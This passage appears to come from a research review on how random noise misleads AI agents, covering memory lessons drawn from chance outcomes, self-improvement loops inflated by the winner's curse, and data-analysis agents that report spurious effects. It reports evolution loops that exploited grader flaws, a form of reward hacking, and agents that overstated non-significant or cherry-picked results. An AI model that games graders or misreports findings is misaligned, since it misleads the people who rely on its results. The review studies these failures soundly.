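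Readers were told only that the memory came from earlier runs of the task. They may have taken the lesson as evidence from failures not shown in the log, when it came from the one failure they already knew about. If so, they counted the same failure twice, and a label naming the source run might have prevented this.

### Differences between models and two rewritten instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first adds three sentences telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given the information the agent had beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The second replaces the separate success and failure instructions with a single one that lets the model answer that nothing needs to change. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

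| Model | Irrelevant note | Original instruction | With the note on judging decisions | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
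| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest effect by Nakayashiki's measure, 35.2 points, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had none. Each model read only its own lessons, so Qwen may write worse lessons, follow them too readily, or both. Swapping lessons between Qwen and Claude would help show which explanation is right.

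How often a model followed an unexplained order to use the worse tool did not predict whether it would switch to that tool after reading its own mistaken lessons. Kimi K3 never followed the order, and Grok 4.7 followed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers, yet both switched after reading their lessons. Developers who test an agent's memory only by planting false commands in it could miss this problem.

The single instruction did better on average than the added note, but it changed two things, so the experiment can't show whether the merged wording or the option to change nothing was responsible. Neither rewrite helped Mistral Large 4 much.

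It is also unclear whether the rewrites would make a model overlook lasting faults. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, so a model that ignored all failures would have scored perfectly, even though it would miss a tool that had really broken. Each rewrite needs to be tested on a mix of temporary and lasting faults before anyone adopts it.

Nakayashiki lists several other limits. The worlds were artificial, the reader could choose only between two tools, and he did not estimate how often real agents face such a choice. No memory item restated the failure without giving advice, so some of the effect may come from mentioning the failure twice. He also relied on Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models that showed no effect, for much of the design and analysis, but a fixed rule scored the answers, which left little room for favouritism.

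### Letting the agent check the run behind a lesson

If agents follow bad lessons because they can't check them, access to the original run should help. Lee and colleagues built a memory called WikiTrace that links each lesson to a summary of its source run and to the full record. They prompt the agent to open the record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run.

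The test used DeepSeek V4 Flash on eight sets of tasks. It measured harm by how often the agent failed with memory on tasks it had solved in at least two of three runs without memory. This failure rate was 6.5% when the agent had only the lessons and 4.5% when it could also open the source runs. Average scores rose from 87.0 to 90.2.

Both failure rates need to be compared with the failure rate when the agent is rerun without memory, a control that many studies omit. When Lee and colleagues ran this control, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it had previously solved. Researchers who compare one run with memory to one run without it could easily blame the memory for failures that were due to chance.

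The same problem affects their analysis of causes. They collected 355 failures on tasks the agent had solved three times out of three without memory, and had a language model look for the cause of each. It traced 52% to a memory item the agent had followed, including 20% where the item was wrong. It found no link to memory in the other 48%. Some of those are probably bad luck, since an agent with an 80% chance of solving a task will solve it three times in a row about half the time, and then fail the next attempt 20% of the time.

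Lessons from failed runs were riskier. In two of the benchmarks, the agent broke previously solved tasks most often when it had only lessons from failures, in 9.3% and 9.4% of cases. Access to the source runs lowered these rates to 7.1% and 8.9%. But lessons from failures also raised scores more than lessons from successes did, so an agent that discarded its failed runs would lose useful information.

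An agent can catch a lesson that contradicts what happened by checking it against the run it came from, but that one run can't show whether a failure was random. To judge that, the agent needs a record of many runs and has to give that record enough weight. Some of Nakayashiki's readers followed the lesson even though they could see hundreds of runs.

### Chance and grading errors in web agents' memories

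Nakayashiki assigned the outcomes in his experiment, so it can't show whether chance outcomes get into memory in ordinary use. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that wrote their own lessons while working through long series of web tasks. They mostly used GPT-5-mini to test ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable procedures from successful runs.

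In one case, the agent had to check whether Duquesne University was within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh Airport. The map site didn't display a route, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance from the coordinates, multiplied it by 1.3 and estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes. It answered "yes", which was correct, and stored the method as a "reliable fallback". The earlier in a run the agent stored this lesson, the more often it retrieved it in later tasks.

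The success was only partly luck, because a rough estimate is good enough when the limit is an hour. Such an estimate would often be wrong on a task that asked for the exact travel time. Unlike Nakayashiki's readers, this agent had no log of how often the method worked, which may be why a success with a poor method spread here but not in his experiment.

Errors in grading can enter memory in the same way. In another task, the agent had to find how much a customer had spent on a certain day. It found no orders and correctly answered $0.00. The automatic grader failed to match "0.00" to the reference answer "0" and marked it wrong. The agent then stored a lesson to look for purchases under other accounts, guest checkouts and outside marketplaces. The error came from a consistent fault in the grader, not random noise, but the agent had no way to tell that its answer had been right.

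These cases show that false lessons arise in practice, but not how much they lower performance. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, the agent solved 54.8% without memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank, averaged over three runs of each. A difference at least that large would occur 23% of the time if memory had no effect. With six runs of each, the probability fell to 7%, which is still inconclusive.

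Results on WebArena were worse when Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, which normally start with easier ones. ReasoningBank then averaged about 50%, 4.5 points below the agent without memory. More informative feedback and a clearer writing prompt raised its scores by 2.9 points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other, but they stayed below the score without memory. On VisualWebArena, a similar benchmark with images, the agent with ReasoningBank scored slightly above the agent without memory in both shuffled orders.

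Ye and colleagues also argue that memory amplifies random differences between runs, because an early chance outcome changes what the agent stores and therefore what it does later. The mechanism is plausible, and the map example fits it. With GPT-5-mini, the standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons. But each standard deviation came from only three runs, and the two memory methods shared the same baseline runs, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. With two other models, the standard deviation rose in 7 of 12 and 5 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

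### Misleading cues that more data won't remove

An agent's memory can also contain associations that are real but not causal. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies these in a benchmark built from four existing sets of tasks. In one example, an agent has to heat an object. This type of task leads the harness to retrieve memories that mention a microwave, and also makes going to the microwave the right action. The agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one, even in tasks where this is wrong.

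Statisticians call this confounding: a third factor, here the type of task, produces both the cue and the correct action. The benchmark includes cases with and without a record of the third factor. It also includes collider bias, in which two unrelated things appear related because of how the agent selects what to store.

These errors come from confounding rather than sampling noise. More runs would correct an error caused by a chance failure, because each one reduces that failure's weight in the log. But a confounded association looks just as strong after 10,000 runs as after 100, so the extra data would make an agent more confident in it.

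Memory raised both accuracy and reliance on spurious cues. With Qwen3.6-27B on the ALFWorld tasks, the G-Memory system increased accuracy from 51.9% to 68.9%. The rate of reasoning from spurious cues rose from 10.6% to 48.3% when the third factor was recorded, and from 7.3% to 73.7% when it wasn't. Part of this increase comes from the comparison itself, since an agent without memory can hardly follow a cue found in memory. The test questions were also designed to trigger the error, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in normal use.

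The paper's remedy, CAMEL, changes how the memory system represents its entries. Such a system typically stores each entry as a vector h, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning, and retrieves the entries whose vectors best match the current situation. Entries written in the same step of a task share a context, such as the room the agent was in. CAMEL estimates this shared part as the average μ of the step's vectors and stores h − μ instead of h, leaving what is specific to each entry. At retrieval, it identifies directions in which entries differ more between steps than within them, and ranks entries lower if they depend heavily on those directions.

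With G-Memory and a Llama 4 model on ALFWorld, CAMEL raised accuracy from 83.4% to 91.0%. It also lowered the rate of spurious reasoning, from 41.9% to 22.9% when the third factor was recorded and from 57.6% to 38.3% when it wasn't.

CAMEL would probably do little about a lesson written from bad luck. Advice to start with the other tool is specific to its entry, so it would remain after the subtraction. CAMEL could help with good luck, however, because it stores entries based on how much they differ from existing ones, regardless of whether the run succeeded. If a method works 30% of the time, a memory that keeps only successful runs, as Agent Workflow Memory does, would contain the method's successes and none of its failures.

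## Why do self-modifying agents keep changes that did not help?

An agent can add a lesson to its memory without testing whether it helps. Systems that change their own prompts, skills (written instructions for a type of task) or harness usually do test each change and keep it only if the score goes up. But the score depends partly on chance, so some useless or harmful changes pass the test, and the system records them as improvements.

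### From proposal to accepted change

In each round, a language model called the proposer reads the results of earlier attempts and writes one or more new versions. The system runs the agent with each version on a set of tasks and scores it. If a new version scores higher than the current one, a selection rule replaces the current version with the new one, and the next round starts from there. The model's weights never change.

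A false commit is a change that the system keeps because it scored higher by chance. *PACE* (2026) points out that one run can apply the selection rule hundreds of times to the same noisy estimate, which is the multiple testing problem.

### Why the winning score is too high

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured noise with a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench, where each score came from 53 test tasks. Suppose a system proposes ten changes that are all equally good and scores each once with that much noise. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should look better than it is by

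1.54 × 4.5 = 6.9 points.

The multiplier is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. A system that tries more useless changes therefore reports a larger gain.

Real differences between the candidates reduce this error but don't remove it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the share of the winner's lead that is real as

s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and e that of the noise. With s = 2 and e = 4.5, the share is 16%. The best scorer among ten candidates then leads the average candidate by 7.6 points on the test, but is really only about 1.2 points better. A test without noise would have found a candidate 3.1 points better than average.

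Picking the top scorer is the best choice if the agent knows nothing else about the candidates. The agent goes wrong when it treats that candidate's score as an accurate measure of its performance, or lets the candidate replace a current version that is actually better. Suppose a change makes the agent 4.5 points worse, and the noise in the comparison also has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The change will still score higher than the current version 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to gain 2.4 points on average.

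### Reported gains and real ones

Hu and Tang measured this inflation in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and solving school math problems. The model wrote four rewrites per round, and Hu and Tang checked the results on 600 separate questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version.

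In the preregistered part of the study, loops that selected on 16 questions ended with a score 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Some of the reported progress was real. GEPA, a method that evolves prompts, reported a gain of 38.8 points on question sorting when it had 16 validation questions, and the true gain was 19.2. On bank queries it reported 18.8 points, but the true gain was only 1.2. (GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so they don't contain this inflation.)

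Much of this noise comes from which questions happen to be in the small set, so rerunning the agent on the same 16 questions would not remove it.

An inflated score also makes the current version harder to beat, an effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. If a version with 70% true accuracy scores 80% by luck, a later version has to score above 80% on the same questions to replace it. This blocks many harmful changes, but it can also block a real improvement of several points. Their results are consistent with lock-in. On 16 questions, the measured gain from changes accepted against an already selected version was 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 points expected on fresh questions.

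### How an early difference can change a whole attempt

Agents' scores also vary because attempts at the same task soon diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues identified the first token at which two attempts differed. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, the median was the fifth token in the simpler of their two harnesses, and setting the temperature to zero moved it only to the 56th. The difference stays in the context, so it can lead to a different tool call and then a different plan.

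In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Two attempts at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first attempt searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

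On many tasks, an attempt succeeds or fails by chance. DeepSWE-preview in the larger harness solved 34.4% of tasks in an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so for about 37% of tasks, five attempts would include both successes and failures.

The early split doesn't prove that early differences matter most. Two sampled texts nearly always differ within a few words, and a later random choice could have decided the outcome of the Django task. Researchers could test this by restarting many attempts from the same midpoint and measuring how much the outcomes still vary.

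### Noise in the score and differences between runs

In a self-modifying system, the outcome of a single attempt can determine which version the next round starts from. Zeng and colleagues argue that such systems stall mainly because they can't identify good changes from noisy scores, not because models fail to propose any.

Zeng and colleagues tested seven methods with six models on four benchmarks, though the most expensive experiments used only some of the models. Four methods change text that the agent reads. GEPA changes the prompt, SkillOpt-Lite and Trace2Skill change skills, and ReasoningBank changes the memory. The other three, HarnessLens, Meta-Harness and AHE, change the harness. The researchers completed 1,030 evolution runs, at least eight for each combination of method, model and benchmark. Each run started from the original version and produced a final one, which they scored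 8 or 16 times.

This design let them split the variance of a reported score into two parts:

Var(score) = σ² + τ².

Evaluation noise, σ², is how much the score varies when the same final version is retested. Run-to-run variance, τ², is how much the final version's true quality differs between evolution runs. The estimate of τ² is the variance of the final versions' average scores minus the evaluation noise left in those averages.

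The relative sizes of test noise (σ) and real differences between evolution runs (τ) vary widely. On Terminal-Bench, SkillOpt-Lite with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a σ of 3.9 points and an estimated τ of zero, so its runs produced about equally good versions and nearly all the variation came from the test. GEPA with GPT-5.6 Luna had a σ of 3.6 and a τ of 6.0. Scoring one final version more times would reduce the test noise, but only more evolution runs can average out the differences between runs.

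### How many runs does a comparison need?

To compare two methods, researchers need enough evolution runs of each to average out both kinds of variance. For a true difference of Δ points, Zeng and colleagues give the number of runs per method as

N ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²),

if each final version takes the test once. Here z₁ = 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

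They surveyed 171 results in nine papers and found that the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, the standard deviation of a single run scored once was typically about 4.1 points, so

N ≥ 2 × (2.80 / 3.4)² × 4.1² = 22.8,

or 23 runs per method. The same margin takes about 5 runs on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA and 19 on ALFWorld. A margin of 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench takes 181. If both methods varied as much as GEPA did with GPT-5.6 Luna, even the 3.4-point margin would take 67.

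Bjarnason and colleagues' table of required runs follows the same logic. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, typical of their 500-task benchmark, an agent needs 9 runs to show a 2-point improvement and 36 to show a 1-point improvement.

None of the 171 published results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged over more than one evolution run. When Zeng and colleagues drew one run per method at random from their own data, the top scorer among the four text-changing methods was truly the best 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for a guess. On the other benchmarks, it was the best 51 to 73% of the time. A wrong pick may matter little, because the methods' true averages are often within a point or two of each other. But when a paper reports such a ranking as a finding, the ranking is probably due to luck.

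### Were there useful changes to find?

A system could also fail because the proposer never writes anything useful. To check, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills based on attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tested each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. A randomly chosen skill gave a success rate of 49.2%, while choosing the best skill for each task gave an estimated 61.8%.

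Most of that rise comes from the winner's curse. In simulations where all 100 skills were equally good, the same estimation method gave 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that some skills really were better than others.

Zeng and colleagues also note that the best single skill reached 57.5% across the ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average skill. Chance could produce a lead this large. Each skill's average comes from 160 attempts and has a standard error of up to 4 points, so the best of 100 equally good skills could be expected to score up to 10 points above the average.

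### Picking the better of two candidates

For the selection test, Zeng and colleagues used a second pool of 100 skills and 11 tasks. The selection rule used one attempt with each skill, and the remaining attempts measured how good the skill was. The rule picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time (± 1.9 points). Language models that read the full record of the attempt did no better, at 45 to 49%.

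An estimated 62.1% of the skills that the rule accepted as replacements for the starting version were worse than that version, compared with 30.5% of the whole pool. The 95% interval is 42.9 points either way, or about 19% to 100%, so the experiment can't show whether the rule was better or worse than accepting skills at random.

The 49.7% is less surprising if Zeng and colleagues compared the skills one task at a time, as they seem to have done, because a single attempt at a task only passes or fails. If one skill succeeds with probability p and a worse one with probability q, and a coin flip settles ties, the comparison picks the better skill with probability 1/2 + (p − q)/2, which is only 55% even when their success rates differ by ten points.

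A real system usually adds up results over many tasks. The Terminal-Bench evolution runs used 18 validation tasks. With that many tasks and success rates near 50%, a system would pick the better version about 73% of the time if that version were ten points better on every task, and 57% of the time if it were three points better. The system does better than chance, but it can barely detect improvements of the size that most methods report.

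### How the errors build up over rounds

Zeng and colleagues then re-tested every version produced by 32 evolution runs of SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA on Terminal-Bench. The original runs had attempted each validation task once per version, and the re-test aimed for eight attempts. The runs had recorded final gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the re-test found changes of only −3.2 to +0.4 points. The tasks were the same both times, so adaptation to those tasks doesn't explain the drop. Nearly all of the recorded progress came from luck in single attempts.

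Although all the runs started from the same version, their true quality also diverged, with a standard deviation of 2.0 to 4.9 points by the last round, depending on the method and model. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to selection errors that add up like the steps of a random walk. That is probably part of the explanation, but the runs would have diverged somewhat even with perfect selection, because their proposers wrote different changes.

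An experiment that reduced the noise gives better evidence that noise holds the loop back. Zeng and colleagues repeated SkillOpt-Lite with 16 validation attempts per task instead of one. The average final test score over 16 evolution runs rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. In the single-attempt runs, an ordinary version would sometimes score about 80% by luck and become the current version. Later versions couldn't beat that score, and progress stopped within four rounds. This is the lock-in that Hu and Tang describe. Using 16 attempts reduces the problem, but each validation test takes 16 times as much compute.

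### Why the largest gains came from shortcuts

Some published gains are far too large to be noise. Improvements of 10 to 40 points appear on several benchmarks, both in the original papers and in runs by Zeng and colleagues. They audited these gains and found that most came from a shortcut in the grading.

In SpreadsheetBench, for example, an agent edits spreadsheets. The grader released with one of the methods read formula cells without calculating them, so it counted every formula as an empty cell. GPT-5.4 nano scored 33.5% at first and 64.6% after evolution. Adding one sentence that told the unmodified agent to write computed values instead of formulas was alone enough to raise its score to 62.5%. In LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice test, 85 of the 177 questions include the option that a stronger result can be proved, and that option is correct in all 85.

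Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark where evolution gained more than 3 points, a single sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Zeng and colleagues wrote each sentence after studying the evolved versions, so the test shows that one rule was enough, but not that the versions contained nothing else of value. After they repaired the graders, the median gain from evolution fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

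In these cases the loop had found a real regularity, since the grader consistently rewarded the behaviour, and the reward was large enough to detect. All eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano discovered the rule about spreadsheet values when it added about 30 points to the score. With the repaired grader, the rule still added about 6 points, because the replacement software couldn't calculate some formulas. But 6 points is only two or three tasks in a validation set of 39, and just 2 of the 12 versions evolved under that grader kept the behaviour.

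Held-out tasks don't always expose a shortcut. *Bad Genius* (2026) explains that if every task in a benchmark shares the flaw that the shortcut exploits, the gain carries over to new tasks from the same benchmark.

Large gains can also be real. On ALFWorld, two of the harness-changing methods raised scores by 16 to 32 points with two of the models, because the original agent kept only the last two steps of its history. One run that changed only this setting gained 29 points.

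*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, without access to test results, an evolved harness averaged 67.4% across three models, compared with 68.2% for the original. Sampling five attempts with the original harness and letting the model choose one gave 72.3%. But on long games with detailed feedback, revising the harness for each game beat repeated refinement of the attempts by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another.

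### A selection rule or a mistaken belief?

A rule that keeps the highest-scoring version can accept a useless change even if no model has judged it useful, because the rule only compares two scores. The model misreads the result only if it concludes that the change worked when the evidence it has seen doesn't support that. In both cases noise affects later work, because the next round starts from the accepted version. The two problems need different fixes, because a stricter rule won't correct the model's conclusion, and better judgement in the model won't help if the harness ignores it.

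*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AHE, whose rule is to keep the highest-scoring version. For each edit, the agent also records which tasks it expects the edit to fix and which the edit might break.

With this rule, the reported score on Terminal-Bench rose from 69.7% to 77.0% in a single ten-round run. The run used the same 89 tasks for selection and reporting, so the winner's curse must account for some of the gain. But the gain was not all luck, because the new harness also raised scores by 2.3 to 10.1 points in five other model settings that played no part in the selection. Zeng and colleagues got less favourable results when they tested AHE on separate Terminal-Bench tasks, with average changes of −4.1, −0.8 and +4.8 points for three models.

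Only 33.7% of the tasks that the agent expected to fix improved in the next round, compared with 6.5% for random predictions. It foresaw just 11.1% of the tasks that got worse. The comparison with random predictions makes the agent look better than it was, because random predictions include tasks that already pass and can't improve. Random guesses among only the failing tasks might be right about 20% of the time. The agent made its predictions before it saw the new scores, so they show how well it understood its edits, not how it interpreted noisy results afterwards.

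In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the proposer keeps a document of its beliefs, each with a confidence level and the evidence for and against it. After every test, the proposer compares its prediction with the result and revises the document. On the held-out tasks of all five benchmarks, the loop scored 2.2 to 15.2 points higher with the document than without it. A separate model predicted the effects of edits better with the document than with a falsified copy, so at least some of the beliefs were informative. But most versions got only one attempt per task, so a lucky result could still seem to support a wrong belief.

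In Karim and Keon's *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), the models chose the winner themselves instead of following a fixed rule. In a simulated laboratory, five models had 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. They could use each measurement to test a new candidate or repeat an earlier one. The noise in each reading had a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value.

On the main, computer-generated set of candidates, only 14% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's measurements were repeats, and it usually chose a winner it had measured once. Its choice fell 0.38 short of the best candidate it had measured, on a scale where the best possible value was 8.76. A simple scripted strategy fell 0.23 short. Karim and Keon replayed Gemini's campaigns with repeats in the last round, but this recovered only about a quarter of the shortfall.

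Three other models made the opposite mistake and spent 75 to 94% of their measurements on repeats. They still spent half or more on repeats even when the readings were exact, so caution about noise can't be the main reason. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, which suggests that they had run short of candidates to try.

Gemini chose as if it wrongly trusted single high readings, but its choices don't prove that it did. With no measurements left, even a model that knew the top reading was inflated should usually have chosen the same candidate. Gemini's clearer mistake was not repeating the measurement earlier, when it still could.

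## Do data-analysis agents report effects in data that contain none?

Karim and Keon had to infer from Gemini's choices how it interpreted a noisy reading. A data-analysis agent states its conclusion, usually with the supporting statistics, so researchers who know what effects the data contain can check it directly. Nobody knows this for certain with real data, so researchers remove the associations from a real dataset, or simulate data without any, and look at what the agent reports.

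### Why shuffled data make a fair test

A table might have one row per school, listing the number of students per teacher and the average test score. Shuffling each column separately keeps its values, and therefore its average and spread, but pairs one school's student-teacher ratio with another school's score. Any remaining correlation between the columns is due to chance. If an agent confidently answers that schools with fewer students per teacher have higher test scores, that is a false positive.

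A careful analyst who runs one test at the 5% level would report an effect in about 5% of shuffled tables, so only a higher rate suggests a fault in the agent.

Shuffling doesn't test for every kind of false conclusion. It removes confounded associations along with causal ones, so an agent that mistakes confounding for causation could still do well. Shuffling can also produce implausible rows, such as a 22-year-old who has been married for 15 years. An agent that notices such rows may become more cautious than it would be with realistic data that contain no effect.

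### Two hundred analyses of each dataset

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, ran this test on GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. They used 11 datasets, each paired with a yes-or-no question, from BLADE, a benchmark built from published studies. The agent wrote and ran its own analysis, then gave an explanation and a score from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). Its instructions were to answer "no" when a relationship was not consistently statistically significant.

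The agent analysed each dataset 100 times with the real data and 100 times with shuffled data. Across these runs, the researchers made changes that should not affect the answer. They added irrelevant columns, replaced or swapped the column names, or began by stating that the answer was "yes" or "no". On the real data, the type of change explained only about 2.5% of the variation in scores.

Rewolinski and colleagues then applied two checks. A dataset passes the Yes check if the average score on the real data is significantly above 50. To test this, they drew 10,000 new samples with replacement from the 100 scores and counted how often a sample's average was 50 or lower.

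The Overlap check compares the scores on real data with those on shuffled data:

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx.

Here f_real and f_shuffled are smoothed distributions of the scores. The overlap is 0 if the two distributions share no scores and 1 if they are identical. For example, suppose 80% of real-data runs and 10% of shuffled-data runs score above 50, and the distributions have the same shape within each half of the scale. The upper half then contributes 0.1 to the overlap and the lower half contributes 0.2, for a total of 0.3. A dataset passes if its overlap is below 0.2, a threshold the researchers chose.

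| Question | Mean score, shuffled data (SD) | Mean score, real data (SD) | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 7 (6) | 70 (4) | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 27 (17) | 94 (7) | 0.02 | Both |
| Do players with darker skin get more red cards? | 23 (5) | 64 (10) | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30 (11) | 70 (7) | 0.07 | Both |
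| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 (6) | 53 (16) | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 (11) | 56 (20) | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which monkeys win a contest? | 25 (4) | 30 (5) | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 (5) | 28 (9) | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers read faster? | 25 (5) | 21 (10) | 0.68 | Neither |
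| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30 (19) | 21 (15) | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's use of majority cues vary with culture and age? | 32 (20) | 34 (17) | 0.84 | Neither |

On shuffled data, the agent usually answered "no", and its average score never exceeded 32. On five of the questions (instructors, red cards, monkeys, hurricanes and dyslexia), scores were so low on average and varied so little that at most 4 of the 100 shuffled runs can have scored above 50, whatever the shape of the distribution. That is within the 5% expected of a careful analyst. Scores varied much more on the questions about tooth loss, affairs and majority cues, so confident false answers were probably more common there.

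The five datasets that failed both checks aren't examples of false positives either. The agent mostly answered "no" on the real data too, which may be correct. Relying on a single run is risky, though, because the agent answered "yes" at least once on the real data for every dataset.

Rewolinski and colleagues describe the result on the school dataset, which passed only the Yes check, as an analysis failure. The scores better fit a milder interpretation, that the agent was inconsistent on the real data but rarely reported an effect in the shuffled data. At most a tenth of the shuffled runs can have scored above 50, so most of the overlap between real and shuffled scores must come from real-data runs that answered "no".

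The researchers also simulated outcomes in which the other columns explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation. At 0%, all the datasets failed both checks, as they should. Scores generally rose with the percentage explained, except on two questions that asked about an effect in one direction when it ran in the other.

The agent may have seen the published studies during training, which could push its answers towards the known result. But memory doesn't seem to have been the main influence. On shuffled data, the agent gave its lowest average score, 7, to the question about instructors' looks, even though it answered "yes" to it on real data.

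### How the agent reached a confident "yes"

Rewolinski and colleagues read the explanations behind the false answers and traced most of the errors to two faults. One was misreading the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. A high p-value therefore means that chance could easily produce such a result.

In one shuffled version of the affairs data, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair in the past year. A test of this difference gave a p-value of 0.78, and a regression that adjusted for age, religiousness and other factors gave 0.87. The agent reported both values correctly but still concluded that the data provided evidence that having children makes affairs less likely, and gave a score of 80. In the tooth-loss data, it gave a score of 60 in favour of humans losing more teeth, although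 none of its three comparisons was significant and chimpanzees had lost more teeth than humans.

The other fault was running several tests and trusting the most favourable one. In a shuffled version of the data on majority cues, the agent found no effect of age on whether children copied others (p = 0.50) or on whether they followed the majority (p = 0.76). But one of the eight sites differed from the reference site with p = 0.006, and the agent gave a score of 70 for "substantial but partial support". Its two models contained about 16 such comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value of 0.006 or lower by chance about 9% of the time, so the result was not significant at the 5% level once all 16 are counted.

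The chimpanzee example is less clear. The agent tested age, sex and help, and found an effect only for sex (p = 0.012). Multiplying the p-value by the three tests, a simple correction for multiple testing, gives 0.036, which is still significant. But the agent had also fitted a second model, which found no effect for any of the three factors, and counting those tests raises the result to 0.072, which is not significant. The agent called the answer "a weak yes". An analyst who had planned only the first model would have reported the same false positive without doing anything wrong.

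The questions in the last two examples each cover several factors, which gives noise more chances to produce a "yes". Rewolinski and colleagues don't report how common each fault was, so it isn't clear whether better statistical knowledge or stricter rules about testing would help more.

### Can the agent tell when its answer would not hold up?

If an agent could identify which of its conclusions were fragile, a user could ask it. To test this ability, Rewolinski and colleagues had a fresh session of the same model review each finished analysis, including its code, and estimate how many of 100 repeat analyses, with slightly different but reasonable decisions, would give a higher score. They compared this estimate with the share of the actual runs that had scored higher.

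The rank correlation between the reviewer's estimates and the actual shares was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data (1 is a perfect ranking of the runs, and 0 is no better than chance). Most estimates fell between 30 and 70. The reviewer was poorly calibrated, and it ranked runs less accurately on the shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful.

The task was harder than it sounds, though, because scores on several shuffled datasets had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the reviewer had to tell a typical 25 from a slightly high 28. A user mainly needs to know whether the reviewer would recognise a score of 80 on shuffled data as an outlier, and an overall correlation doesn't show this.

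Actual reruns are more informative, but a few may not be enough. For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs on real data nearly always gave the same classification as 100 runs. The school data needed about 50 runs to match the 100-run classification even half the time, and the mortgage data needed close to 100.

With only two or three runs, the Yes check can itself produce a false positive. If all the scores happen to be above 50, every new sample drawn from them also averages above 50, and the p-value comes out near 0.0001. An agent that answers "yes" half the time would score above 50 on all of three runs one time in eight.

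### How people analysed the same data

The question about red cards comes from a study in which 29 research teams analysed the same football data. Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the teams' reports on the same scale as the agent's analyses. On average, 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agent's counted as a "yes". With only 29 human reports, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

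The distributions differed more clearly, with the agent's scores clustering around 70 and 40 and the human scores spread more evenly. But the agent scored its own conclusions and the human teams did not score theirs, which could account for some of the difference. The human teams also worked only with the real data, so the comparison can't show whether people would report fewer effects in shuffled data.

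### When the task is to find something

The agents in these tests had a specific question to answer, whereas those in *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) chose their own. The paper gave four agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result in 54 to 98% of cases, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%.

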